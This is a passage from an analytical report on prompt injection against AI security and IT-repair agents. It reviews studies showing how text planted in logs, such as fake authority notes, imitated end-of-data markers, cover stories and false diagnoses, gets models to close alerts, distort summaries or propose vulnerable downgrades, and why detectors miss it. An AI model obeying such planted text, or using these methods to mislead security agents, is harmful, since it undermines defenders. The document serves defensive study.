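Elastic gives legal compliance, privacy and an organisation's own data policy as the reasons for its masking. Its documentation for the security assistant doesn't mention prompt injection. Privacy masking hides values that could identify a person or a machine, whoever wrote them, while injection filtering looks for text that might change what the model does. A privacy mask can therefore hide an employee's name but let through an injected instruction in a command line.

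Administrators of the Observability assistant can turn on masking rules that search for patterns, such as email addresses, or that use a small model to recognise the names of people, organisations and places. Elastic warns that this model often misses names inside JSON, a structured format common in logs. Even if it found every name, it would leave an instruction such as "please water the office plants on friday" unmasked, because the sentence doesn't contain a name.

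Masking a whole field stops injected text in that field and is more reliable than a guardrail classifier (a filter that scans text for prompt injection), because it replaces the text with a placeholder without having to recognise an injection. But masking also hides evidence from the model, such as a strange username that may be the first sign of an attack.

Microsoft documents some injection filtering but doesn't publish a comparable list of fields. For Security Copilot, its AI product for security teams, Microsoft mentions "optional" classifiers that detect indirect prompt injection. It doesn't say whether they are on by default, which fields they scan, or what happens to a record they flag. It reports "strong protection rates" in tests, without figures. Its general filters for harmful content run in "annotation mode", which presumably means that they label the content instead of blocking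 it, since analysts need to see what attackers wrote. It is unclear whether the injection classifiers work the same way.

Microsoft says that Copilot in Defender, the version built into its security portal, explains suspicious scripts and command lines, and that its file summaries include strings found in the file. Comments in a PowerShell script are therefore likely to reach the model unless Microsoft removes them first. Sygnia's "log prompt poisoning" used such comments. Microsoft also tested Copilot in Defender against instructions hidden in emails, documents and security alerts, but it doesn't publish the results. It counted a test as passed if the model did not follow the instructions.

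Google says its triage agent starts with the "indicators, entities, and TTPs" (attacker tactics, techniques and procedures) in an alert, then gathers more data to plan the investigation. Entities would normally include users and machines, but it is unclear from this description whether the model receives the original text of a username. Analysts have some means of checking, because Google Cloud shows the agent's intermediate steps in a timeline. Gemini Cloud Assist, a separate Google product, reads raw log entries.

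Product documentation therefore gives only part of the answer. The alternative is to put marked text into every field and check which text comes through. Seymour, who works at the software company Salesforce, took this approach in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference. Seymour listed the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text injected into each field reached the agents built on the SIEM and whether it influenced them.

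The abstract lists four possible effects: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, agents that can't finish their analysis, and tool calls directed by the attacker. The study is meant to separate the realistic effects from the theoretical ones, but the abstract gives no results and names no fields, products or success rates. The design would still fill an important gap. SpiderLabs tested whole agents on a handful of records, and Pandey and Bhujang tested many records but pooled their fields. A field-by-field test on a real SIEM could show, for instance, whether injections in usernames fail because models ignore them or because they never reach the model.

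### Retrieval as a gate

The distinction between text that never arrives and text that a model ignores can be written as a formula. If the model can follow injected text only after retrieval has put the record in its context, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The attack's success rate is the probability that the record reaches the model with the injected text intact, multiplied by the probability that the model then follows the injected instructions. If half of all searches retrieve the record intact and the model follows the instructions in one of five such cases, the attack succeeds 10% of the time.

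A success rate of zero can therefore mean either that the model read the injected text and resisted the attack, or that retrieval missed the record. In the second case, the test provides no information about the model, and a slightly different question from the analyst might have retrieved the record. The first version of the study in Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* could not separate these explanations, so the second version also recorded whether retrieval had selected the entry with the injected text.

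How easily an attacker can get a record retrieved depends on the retrieval method. Some systems search for excerpts that resemble the analyst's question, so the attacker's record competes with everything else in the store. An agent that triages an alert instead starts with the records behind that alert. In the mock example, the attacker can trigger the alert by failing five logins in a minute, and the chance of retrieval is then close to 100% if the alert copies the original fields. Triage agents are therefore more exposed at this step than a general search tool, and their safety depends mostly on the other factor.

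Retrieval and compliance also affect each other. Changing retrieval alters the text around the injection in the context, which may change how often the model complies, so a compliance rate from one set-up can't simply be multiplied by a retrieval rate from another.

### The Blind Sentinel study

Emerging Evaluations Project built a small log summariser and put injected text into the user agent of simulated web requests. The text was meant to make the summary direct the analyst to an attacker's email address. The summariser used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and pastes the closest matches into the prompt.

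The prompt told the model that it was a SOC analyst and asked for a red or green status and a one-paragraph summary. It specifically asked about login anomalies and directory traversal (attempts to reach files outside a website's folder). The log excerpts appeared in the middle of the instructions, with no warning that their text might be hostile. This design is weak, though perhaps realistic for a small team's in-house tool.

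The study tested five small open models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3 Mini. It varied the number of logs (10, 50 or 100) and the form of the attack. The attack was either a single entry with a plain instruction, several entries that repeated the instruction, or a single entry disguised with security terms from the analyst's question. Each model was run 50 times in each of the nine conditions, for a total of 2,250 runs. The attack succeeded in 362 of them (16.1%).

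| Number of logs | Single plain entry | Repeated entries | Single disguised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% (retrieval selected it every time) | 14.0% | 0% (retrieval never selected it) |
| 100 | 0% (retrieval never selected it) | 1.2% | 0% (retrieval selected it every time) |

The overall success rate is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the mix of conditions. The three conditions with ten logs produced 324 of the 362 successes, a success rate of 43%. The six conditions with more logs produced only 38 successes in 1,500 runs, or 2.5%. A different mix could have produced almost any overall rate between these two.

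Retrieval explains only two of the table's four zeros. It never selected the plain entry among 100 logs or the disguised entry among 50, so those conditions didn't test the models. In the other two conditions, the plain entry among 50 logs and the disguised entry among 100, retrieval selected the entry in every run, but no model followed it.

However, retrieval missed the disguised entry among 50 logs and selected it every time among 100. This is odd, because an entry should be harder to find among more logs. The likely reason is that the search always returns the same excerpts for the same logs and question. If each condition used one fixed set of logs, its 250 runs tested the models many times but the search only once. A different set of ordinary logs around the entry might have reversed the result. The study shows that retrieval can block an attack, but not how often it would.

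The drop in compliance is also surprisingly steep. Qwen followed the plain entry in every run with ten logs and in none with 50, although retrieval selected the entry each time. Emerging Evaluations Project plausibly suggests that the entry had less competition in a small batch. Truncation is another possible explanation. Ollama, the program that ran the models, has often limited the context to a few thousand tokens by default and cut longer prompts to fit. Fifty log entries could exceed that limit. If the project left the default in place, Ollama may have cut the entry from the prompt after retrieval selected it, and the zero would again be no evidence about the model.

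With ten logs, repeating the instruction reduced the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the copies as noise. In the larger batches, however, only repeated instructions worked. With 50 logs, Mistral followed them in 44% of runs, compared with 12% for Qwen, 8% for Phi-3 Mini, 6% for Gemma and none for Llama.

With ten logs, the disguise was no better than the plain instruction (55.6% against 60.4%). Emerging Evaluations Project warns that attackers can imitate relevance to get past retrieval. The concern is reasonable, but the results support it in only one of the two larger batches.

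Averaged over the nine conditions, Qwen complied in 26.4% of runs, Mistral in 26.0%, Llama in 13.8%, Gemma in 11.8% and Phi-3 Mini in 2.4%. The project cautions against choosing a model on this basis, because a low rate may just mean that the model follows instructions poorly, including the analyst's. All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current commercial ones. The project chose models that run locally because organisations may prefer them to save money or keep sensitive logs in-house. The rates are relevant to those organisations but shouldn't be applied to products that use large current models.

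### How investigations recreate the small batch

Emerging Evaluations Project gives several situations in which a summariser would see only about ten logs, so a test of that size may be less artificially easy than it sounds. The network may be quiet, the organisation may be small, or the software may have just started a new log file. An analyst may also have filtered the logs to a few suspicious events. Filtering is probably the most important of these, because it is the normal way to investigate in organisations of any size, and a good filter removes thousands of irrelevant records but keeps the attacker's.

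Security products encourage the same narrowing. When an analyst asks Elastic's assistant about one alert, the context starts with only that alert's data, which is narrower than any condition in the study. SpiderLabs also gave the model one record at a time in its demonstrations.

Token limits can also shrink the batch of alerts. In *Attack Discovery Questions and Feedback*, a thread on Elastic's forum, a customer describes repeatedly exceeding a model's 8,000-token limit and reducing the number of alerts from 30 to 10. A reply explains that prompt size depends on the number of alerts, the fields in each alert and how much data each field holds. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this limit is less of a constraint now.

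Cost is still a reason to give models less to read. Elastic Security Labs reports that Elastic's security team runs fourteen triage agents. In a comparison over 36,822 conversations, a specialised workflow cost $0.69 per alert, compared with $3.42 for a single general agent. A specialised workflow gives each model a narrower job, though it doesn't necessarily read fewer records.

The same team closes some alerts with ordinary database queries before any model sees them. Elastic recommends using a query wherever one can resolve the alert, because queries cost less and give the same result each time. A query with fixed conditions is also safer because it can't follow an instruction in a username, though an attacker who knew the conditions could still try to meet them. The remaining alerts go to the agents, so any injected text has fewer ordinary alerts around it.

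Some features do read larger batches. Elastic's Attack Discovery tool groups related alerts into an account of a possible attack. An older version of Elastic's documentation gives a default of up to 100 alerts and a maximum of 500. Microsoft's incident summaries in Defender can also cover up to 100 related alerts. In number of alerts alone, these batches resemble the study's larger ones, where the attack rarely worked.

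Related alerts differ from a random sample of logs. If one intruder caused most of them, many may contain the same injected text, so the closer comparison is with the repeated entries, which succeeded 14% of the time among 50 logs. But an alert holds many more fields than a web log entry, so the two kinds of batch are hard to compare directly.

If an injection alters an incident summary, everyone who opens the incident may read the altered version for up to a week, because Microsoft keeps the summary that long if the incident hasn't changed. An injection that fails in a summary of 100 alerts may still work later, because an analyst who reads the summary will often open one of the alerts and ask the assistant about it. If that alert contains the injected text, the model receives the text again with almost nothing around it.

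## Types of injected text and their effect on triage labels and summaries

Once a record is in the model's context, the outcome depends mostly on how the attacker worded the injected text and what kind of answer the model has to give. In a May 2026 study, Pandey and Bhujang sorted injected text into four types and measured how each affected labels, summaries and recommendations.

### The four types

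With placeholders for the attacker's words, the four types would look like this in a user agent:

```
direct override        user_agent="[command to drop earlier instructions and give a set answer]"
claim of authority     user_agent="[note in the security team's name approving this activity]"
structural imitation   user_agent="[lookalike of the marker that ends the log data, then a new task]"
encoded appearance     user_agent="[block of characters presented as encoded text]"
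```

A direct override is a command injected into a log. It works only if the model gives it the same weight as a command from the developer or the analyst.

In a false claim of authority, which Pandey and Bhujang call a "persona hijack", the attacker poses as someone the model should believe, such as an administrator. The attack relies on the model being unable to check who wrote the text. It also relies on the claim being relevant to triage. For example, traffic that looks hostile would be harmless if it were part of an approved security test. A human analyst would also want to know about such a test, but could check with the security team.

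In structural imitation ("context manipulation" in the paper), the attacker fakes the marker that ends the log data and follows it with text that looks like the next part of the prompt. The attacker has to guess what the real markers look like, but a rough likeness may be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage influenced models more than its tag did.

Injected text that looks encoded may get past filters that search for suspicious phrases, and it may not stand out in security logs, where encoded strings are common. But the model has to recover the text's meaning before it can act on it, and that step can fail.

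Attackers can combine these types. The text in Nakajima's scheduled task imitated the end of a data structure, claimed to come from a security administrator and gave the model a direct order.

### Results for labels

Pandey and Bhujang used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the analyst. They generated synthetic logs, taking the field structure and attack categories from two public collections of network traffic. Four types of injected text, three tasks and four versions of the prompt gave 48 conditions, each with 200 logs, of which 120 were malicious. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the version of the prompt with no defence.

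The model labeled none of the 120 malicious logs benign when they contained direct overrides, but it labeled 68% of them, or about 82, benign when they contained claims of authority.

The obvious override had no successes in 120 attempts, which suggests that the model rarely mislabelled these logs on its own, so the claims of authority probably caused nearly all of the 68%. The override would be a less reliable control if it made the model more suspicious than usual. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

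Averaged over all three tasks and four types, injections succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences. That average is of little use for judging risk, because an attacker would choose the type that works best. The highest rate, 96%, was for structural imitation in summaries. If the average weights all twelve combinations of task and type equally, the remaining nine average about 17% once the 0%, 68% and 96% results are excluded.

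### Why commands fail and cover stories work

Direct overrides probably failed because Pandey and Bhujang tested them on gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to resist such instructions. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models often gave text from third parties the same priority as the developer's instructions, and proposed training them to rank the sources. Willison noted that gpt-4o-mini was the first OpenAI model to use this technique.

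Ranking instructions by source doesn't obviously help against a false claim of authority, because a sentence saying that a test was approved may contain no instruction to rank. Structural imitation avoids the ranking by making the attacker's text look as if it came from a higher-ranking source. Willison reproduced an early example that got around gpt-4o-mini's instructions and began with a fake end-of-input marker.

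In follow-up work at OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) improved GPT-5-Mini's handling of conflicting instructions with further training. They explain that this behaviour is hard to make robust because conflicts can be subtle and a model can learn the shortcut of refusing too often. Such refusals would be particularly harmful in a security agent. If the agent refused to analyse any log containing hostile text, an attacker could stop an investigation by adding such text, which is close to the "denial of analysis" on Seymour's list of possible effects.

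The clearest comparison of commands and cover stories comes from malware files. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly labelled malicious. Adding override text to the files changed none of the verdicts to benign. A cover story then presented each file as part of a real security product and explained its suspicious abilities as normal for such a product. With the cover story, the model called 30 of the 35 benign.

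They also compared simpler versions of the story. A vague claim that the file was an academic sample changed 40% of the verdicts to benign, a claim that it belonged to an authorised penetration test changed 51%, and a claim that it was a security product testing itself changed 83%. Only the security-product story explained why the file could record the screen and read the clipboard. The penetration-test story offered authorisation but no explanation, and the academic story offered neither. These percentages probably don't carry over to logs, because a log field such as a username has far less room for an explanation than a program file.

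Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran a similar comparison on logs by simulating the systems of a large internet company and having models triage the resulting alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 events and details such as the user's role and usual hours, and was prompted to treat every field as untrusted data. The system closed any alert that the model labeled "benign" with at least 70% confidence.

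Canale first added fixed strings, including override commands and a fake tool call, to fields such as command lines and the reasons staff give when they request emergency access. Canale ran each case with and without the added text. Even when every writable field of an attack's events contained injected text, the text caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close only one case, and to keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. It did not cause Gemini 4 to close any cases, and in some cases it made the model more suspicious.

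Canale then used another model as the attacker, which wrote text to inject, saw the verdict and tried again. Before any injection, flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attacks that the attacker could target. The attacker got it to close 6 of the other 27 at the first attempt and 15 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 without injection. The attacker got it to close 4 of the remaining 24 at the first attempt, and no more with three further attempts per case. The successful texts were cover stories, such as an invented ticket number or a claim that an engineering team had approved an urgent fix.

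When the attacker can't see the security agent's answers, the relevant rates are the first-attempt ones, 22% and 17%. The 56% that flash-lite reached within eight attempts depends on feedback. Some of it may also be luck, because about 10% of verdicts in the earlier paired test changed for reasons unrelated to the injected text. An attacker who tries eight versions will sometimes benefit from such a change.

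Wolf Solutions found the same pattern in an informal test of small, locally run models. The test had only 18 events, eight of them with injected text, and each model was run at most a few times. Qwen 3.5 9B flagged four of the eight as suspicious, including an override in a user agent, but accepted a fake administrator's note in a message that appeared to come from the operating system. Nearly every model accepted nearly every claim of authority. The test is too small for the rates to be reliable, but the Qwen result suggests that models can learn to flag injected text in familiar attacker-writable fields while still accepting text that looks official.

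A cover story differs from typical prompt injection because the model keeps following its own instructions. Choi and colleagues count it as indirect prompt injection because it arrives through the same channel, but they treat the mechanism as different. Common advice is to tell the model that log fields are data and never instructions. Canale's prompt did this, but the cover stories still worked, because that rule doesn't stop the model from accepting false data as true.

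### Why summaries are easier to change than labels

Structural imitation distorted 96% of the summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test, but the word "benign" almost never appeared in them. A summary could fail by omitting or downplaying the attack, without stating that nothing was wrong.

Part of the explanation is that a summary offers more ways to fail. A label is one choice from a short list, and the injected text has to reverse that choice against whatever other evidence the record contains. To write a summary, the model has to decide which events to mention, in what order, and how serious to make them sound. Suppose it makes ten such decisions, and the injected text changes each one independently 10% of the time. The share of summaries with at least one change would be

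$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Real decisions aren't independent, and not every change would matter to an analyst. Still, a study that counts any serious distortion as a successful injection will tend to report higher rates for summaries than for labels, even if the model is equally easy to influence in both tasks.

When a model writes free text, it can also copy in a false address or a reassuring sentence that the attacker supplied, which it can't do in a field that accepts only "benign" or "malicious". LevelBlue's false source addresses reached the analyst through free text.

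Nakajima's experiments give some idea of how much the form of the answer matters. The injected text always told a forensic agent to report that it had found no threat. Nakajima varied the analyst's request, from a detailed one that demanded a structured answer to a casual one that asked for a sentence, and ran each combination of model and request 50 times.

| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
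|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed structured answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

Nakajima attributes the low rates in the first row to the fixed format and objectives. The effect is large, particularly for Qwen, but the requests differed in other ways too. The structured request listed signs of suspicious activity to look for. It also included a sample answer with the verdict already set to "suspicious", which may have made the models more likely to give that verdict. The injected instruction was to write a plain sentence, which didn't fit the required format, so text written to produce a structured answer might do better. In Wolf Solutions' test, one injected text included a complete structured answer, and a model copied it word for word.

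The same test also has examples of the opposite failure, where the summary was right and the label was wrong. One log contained a real attempt to steal a password file, followed by the attacker's remark that it was only a test and should get the lowest severity. A 32-billion-parameter model called sylink named the exploit and described the attempted theft correctly, but gave it the lowest severity. Summaries are therefore not always the weaker output, and an injection may mostly affect the part of the answer it targets.

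### What a monitor of labels would miss

A SOC might track the share of alerts its agent labels benign and investigate if that share suddenly rises. This would probably reveal an attack in which many records carried claims of authority that worked 68% of the time. It would not reveal the distorted summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's test, and neither would searching the summaries for the word "benign".

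A summary can warn of a serious problem and still help the attacker. In examples from Emerging Evaluations Project, the models' summaries described a critical anomaly and urged the analyst to act, but gave the attacker's email address as the place to report it. A check only for missed attacks would have passed these summaries.

Injected text can also lower a model's confidence in a verdict without changing the verdict. When Choi and colleagues gave the files with cover stories to GPT-5.5 Pro, it still called ten of them malicious, but its stated confidence in those verdicts fell by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Claude Opus 4.7, the drop was 0.02. These drops are small, but they could affect the order in which analysts open alerts in a queue sorted by confidence.

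Pandey and Bhujang call summarisation the highest-risk task they tested, based on how often the attack worked. In *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster at DEF CON 34 in 2026, Wilson instead argues that teams should watch first for alerts that an agent closes silently. Wilson built a triage agent, altered one piece of evidence at a time and found that a single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict. The agent's reasoning remained coherent, so its wrong verdicts looked sound.

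Wilson's priority seems right for agents that can close alerts, because a closed alert may go unseen, while someone who reads a distorted summary can still open the log. If an assistant only writes summaries, the analyst may read only the summary, and checking labels would provide almost no protection.

### The simulated analyst

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program with fixed rules that stands in for the language model. It costs nothing to run and gives the same answer every time, so it is useful for checking that test software still runs. But it was a poor predictor of the real model's behavior. Direct overrides suppressed 92% of malicious labels in the simulation and 0% with gpt-4o-mini.

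This is probably because a simulation contains its designer's assumptions about how models behave. Direct overrides are the best-known form of prompt injection, so a designer might naturally write a rule that makes the simulated model obey them. A team that tested its defences only on this simulation could spend most of its effort blocking commands that its real model already ignores. Its results would also look impressive, because a filter that catches obvious commands would reduce the simulated success rate from 92% to nearly nothing.

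For this reason, injection rates measured without a live model are weak evidence, even if the logs are realistic. Results from live models also go out of date, and Pandey and Bhujang advise repeating the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes. The model they tested was nearly two years old when they published. Canale's results suggest that part of the pattern still holds for a current model, since Gemini 4 also ignored fixed commands but accepted some cover stories. Canale tested only verdicts, so the 96% figure for summaries has no comparable update.

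### LogInject and text split across entries

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher overall attack success rate in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Their benchmark, LogInject-1.0, has 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contain adversarial text. They tested three production language models against attacks with four aims: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information, and taking control of the model's output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the models, and up to 88.2%.

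If 88.2% was the highest of the three models' rates, the lowest must have been at least 73.8%, or the average would be lower. The three models would then be about equally vulnerable. That would be unusual, because the models that Emerging Evaluations Project tested differed widely on the same attacks.

Karanjai and colleagues also introduced a technique they call Context Stitching, in which the attacker divides the injected text among several log entries. Using the harmless sentence from the failed login example, the entries might look like this:

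```
time=10:15:22  event=4625  account_name="please water"
time=10:15:23  event=4625  account_name="the office plants"
time=10:15:24  event=4625  account_name="on friday"
```

If a sentence is split across three entries, a filter that examines one entry at a time never checks the whole sentence, but the model receives all three in one context and can combine them. In principle, this also makes short fields more useful to an attacker, because no single field has to hold the whole text.

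Context Stitching succeeded 76.4% of the time, about seven percentage points below the 83.4% average. An attacker accepts the lower success rate to avoid that kind of filter.

Splitting the text also makes the injection less likely to work, because retrieval has to return every piece to the model. If retrieval selects each entry independently with probability $r$, all $k$ pieces arrive with probability $r^k$. With three pieces and a 90% chance for each, that is 73%. Entries from the same source within a few seconds are likely to be retrieved together, so the real reduction may be smaller, especially when an agent reads all the events behind an alert. It may be larger if the SIEM groups repeated events and shows only one of them.

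### Why the two studies' rates differ

Pandey and Bhujang's average without defences was 26.6%, and LogInject's was 83.4%. Other experiments show that several differences between studies could each produce a gap this large, so the averages don't establish that LogInject's models were three times as vulnerable.

The wording of injected text affects how often it succeeds. In Choi and colleagues' test, replacing a command with a cover story raised the success rate from 0% to 86% on the same model and files. Pandey and Bhujang's average success rate includes direct overrides, which never changed a label. A benchmark that used mostly effective wording would have a higher average on the same model.

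The choice of model can matter as much. With the same cover story, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 30 of Choi and colleagues' 35 files benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of them benign.

The measured success rate of an injection can depend on which label changes count as success. Choi and colleagues report a strict rate, which counts files whose label changed from malicious to benign, and a soft rate, which also counts those that changed to "suspicious" or "unknown". For GPT-5.5 Pro, the strict rate was 0% and the soft rate was 71%.

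Even the 71% is probably too high. It rests on the assumption, drawn from Gemini's verdicts, that GPT-5.5 Pro had originally called all 35 files malicious. But the study's confidence results show that GPT-5.5 Pro had called at least nine of them suspicious before the attack, so the cover story lowered at most 16 of the 35 verdicts, or 46%.

Success also means something different for each of LogInject's four aims. A false alarm and an information leak both count as successes, although neither hides an attack. Some of these aims may be easier to achieve than a wrong label, just as distorting a summary is.

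A model's ordinary mistakes can also inflate the rate. Canale tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, before training it in triage. It closed 85% of the attack cases when they contained no injected text, and 90–93% when they did. Reporting only the second figure would make the attack look much more effective than it was, because the injected text added only five to eight percentage points. Ordinary mistakes are an unlikely explanation for Pandey and Bhujang's 68%, because their rate for direct overrides was 0%. LogInject's 83.4% would be easier to interpret beside the models' error rates on the same entries without the adversarial text.

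The two averages therefore can't show which models are safer, or whether the problem got worse between May and July 2026. A fair comparison would require running both sets of injected text on the same models and scoring the answers with the same rules.

Neither study's results can show how often an attack would succeed in a working SOC. Real logs are mostly routine, but 60% of the logs in Pandey and Bhujang's data were malicious, and 20% of LogInject's entries were adversarial. In Canale's simulation, which was meant to be more realistic, about 420,000 events a day produced only 85 alerts for the model to read.

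A real SIEM's processing, which Seymour set out to test, would also affect what reached the model. These studies count an attack as successful when the model gives a wrong answer. Measuring how often an analyst would notice the mistake, or open the original log anyway, would require an experiment with people in it.

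## False diagnoses planted in telemetry

A false diagnosis planted in telemetry can get an agent to damage the system it is meant to repair, much as a cover story gets a triage model to treat an attack as harmless. Pasquini and colleagues (first posted August 2025, published at USENIX Security 2026) injected text into the telemetry that IT-repair agents read. The text blamed an incident on a plausible but wrong cause and recommended a harmful repair. In 90% of trials, the agent proposed that repair as its own answer.

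### A shortcut instead of an order

A false diagnosis leaves the agent's task unchanged, as a cover story does and an override does not. The agent still looks for the cause of the incident and a remedy, and the injected text supplies both. The remedy may be worded as an instruction, but one for fixing the fault the agent is already investigating.

Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In the CyberWire interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust. It could put the dust back on the floor and collect it again, scoring well but leaving the house dirty. The vacuum's designers left that shortcut open by accident, whereas in the adversarial version an attacker creates one on purpose, so that the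 agent can submit a ready-made diagnosis instead of working through the telemetry.

The name is partly an analogy. Nobody was scoring or training the agents during an incident, and the experiments don't show that the agents accepted the diagnosis because it was less work. They may have had no better explanation. When Pasquini and colleagues gave one of their agents 12 tasks with real faults and no attack, it succeeded in 18 of 36 runs, but in none of the nine that required a diagnosis.

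### From a failed request to a downgrade

The attacker first learns what the target exposes to the public, such as its server software and the pages that accept input. This helps the attacker invent a believable fault. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants an online shop to go back to an old version of MySQL, a widely used database, because that version has a known security flaw.

The next step is to get the text into the telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues built a tool called AIOpsDoom, which lists the places where a web application accepts input and sends requests with the injected text in each of them. It also requests pages that don't exist, since error messages often repeat the input that caused them. One run against a test social network sent 120 requests and produced 29 records containing the text. For the database example, a simplified record might look like this:

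```
level=error  service=shop  message="Unknown product id"
referrer="[claim that a database upgrade is causing these errors]
          [advice to return to an older version]"
```

The agent then has to read the record. Some agents start when an alert appears, others when a user files a ticket or on a schedule. A burst of failed requests can trigger an alert, so the requests that deliver the text can also start the agent. These failed requests also make the diagnosis more believable, because the agent finds real errors that need an explanation.

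Finally, the agent proposes the downgrade as the fix for a compatibility problem. If an engineer or another agent carries it out, the attacker can exploit the old flaw.

In one test by Pasquini and colleagues, an agent wrote before reading the logs that the metrics showed no clear anomaly and that the logs might explain the errors. After reading them, it wrote that the logs indicated the cause and that it should now submit its findings. In the researchers' walkthrough of this attack, the false diagnosis appeared in place of the username in an error message about an unregistered user, and the agent did not question why it was there.

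### The trials

The researchers used three applications from AIOpsLab, a benchmark for IT-repair agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel reservation system. They combined these with two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful remedies. The remedies were downgrading software to a vulnerable version, adding an untrusted source of software packages, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials.

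A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's, whether or not anyone applied it. Another model made this comparison, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 cases they checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in 162 trials. Adding up the detailed results by application and model gives:

| Application | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
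| Online shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Hotel reservations | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

The hotel system was the hardest to attack because its telemetry recorded only the requested web addresses, and URL encoding garbled the injected text by replacing spaces and some punctuation with codes.

The attack succeeded 84% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 96% with GPT-4o, from which Pasquini and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are safer. But most of that gap comes from the hotel system. On the other two applications, it succeeded in 55 of 60 trials with GPT-4.1 and 58 of 60 with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 may have been better than GPT-4o at rejecting garbled text but not much better at rejecting a false diagnosis. Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

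On the online shop, the attack succeeded in 55 of 60 trials, even though it produced only 5.5 records with injected text per 100 requests.

Downgrades worked slightly better than the other remedies, succeeding in 56 of 60 trials against 53 for each of the others. The researchers suggest this is because a downgrade looks most like a normal repair. That is plausible, since engineers often undo a recent update when something breaks, but a difference of three successes is weak evidence for it.

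They also varied how the agent started, using GPT-4.1 and the more resistant of the two agent designs. The attack succeeded in all 10 trials when an alert for failed logins started the agent, and in 11 of 15 when the agent ran without an alert.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, three times each, on the social network with GPT-4o. None worked, although false diagnoses had succeeded in all 15 trials with the same agent. The agent recognised the text as malicious in about 54% of cases. It sometimes proposed countermeasures, such as limiting requests from the suspicious addresses, so a crude injection can draw attention to the attacker.

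The ordinary injections were a fairly weak baseline. Several were chatbot-style role-play requests, which would look out of place in any log, and none explained the errors. AIOpsDoom also attached labels that presented the injected text as a solution or a hint. It apparently did this for the ordinary injections too, so the labels can't account for the whole difference. But the researchers found that labels made the false diagnoses more effective, and they don't report a success rate for unlabeled ones.

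The three applications also had no real fault during the attacks, so the agents never had to choose between a false diagnosis and a true one. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of IT-repair agents, suggests what might happen if they did, although it involved no attacker. Its agents had to diagnose real faults, and adding unrelated problems lowered the success rate for every combination of agent and model. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because the evidence didn't fit the problem the agent was already pursuing. Agents tended to recover when they checked their own hypotheses, so checking a diagnosis before submitting it might also help against planted ones.

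### Why detectors find little

Pasquini and colleagues tested three guardrail classifiers on each line of text that the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged nothing, so they missed every false diagnosis and had no false positives. DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15% of the false diagnoses and flagged no clean lines.

Guardrail classifiers may miss false diagnoses because they are designed to detect attempts to change the model's task. A sentence attributing errors to a database upgrade makes no such attempt, and an engineer could have written the same sentence in a ticket.

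Another explanation is that, according to Pasquini and colleagues, PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks different from telemetry. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that PIGuard, another detector, caught nearly every injection in a test collection that includes emails and tables, but missed nearly all injections in the output of an agent's tools at the same false-alarm rate.

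The telemetry experiment can't show which explanation matters more. Running the ordinary injections through the same three classifiers would have helped, because those injections had the same format as the false diagnoses but a more suspicious meaning.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, come closer to isolating the effect of meaning. They built 90 cases in which an agent does office work, maintains software or settles disputes between buyers and sellers. Within each case, they kept the harmful outcome the same and changed only the argument for it in the injected text. In a refund dispute, for example, one version is a request for a larger refund, while another is a claim that the recorded price leaves out a repair allowance.

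They then tested a defence in which a model finds and removes injected text. The table gives the average attack success rate across five models for three of their six types of text:

| What the injected text does | No defence | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| States a new objective | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Misinterprets an observation | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Makes a false claim about the current situation | 18.6% | 12.1% |

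The defence removed most of the text that stated an objective but left most of the false claims in place. A false diagnosis belongs mainly to the last two rows, since it misstates what is wrong with a system and what its errors mean. The pattern persisted when Zhang and colleagues reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models whose responses they examined closely, also flagged manipulation least often when it took one of the forms in those two rows.

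Even without a defence, attacks in this study succeeded far less than 90% of the time. The models were mostly newer, but they also had something to check against, because each request named the source to trust, such as the shop's order record. A repair agent rarely has a record that states the true cause of an incident.

### What the reviewer sees

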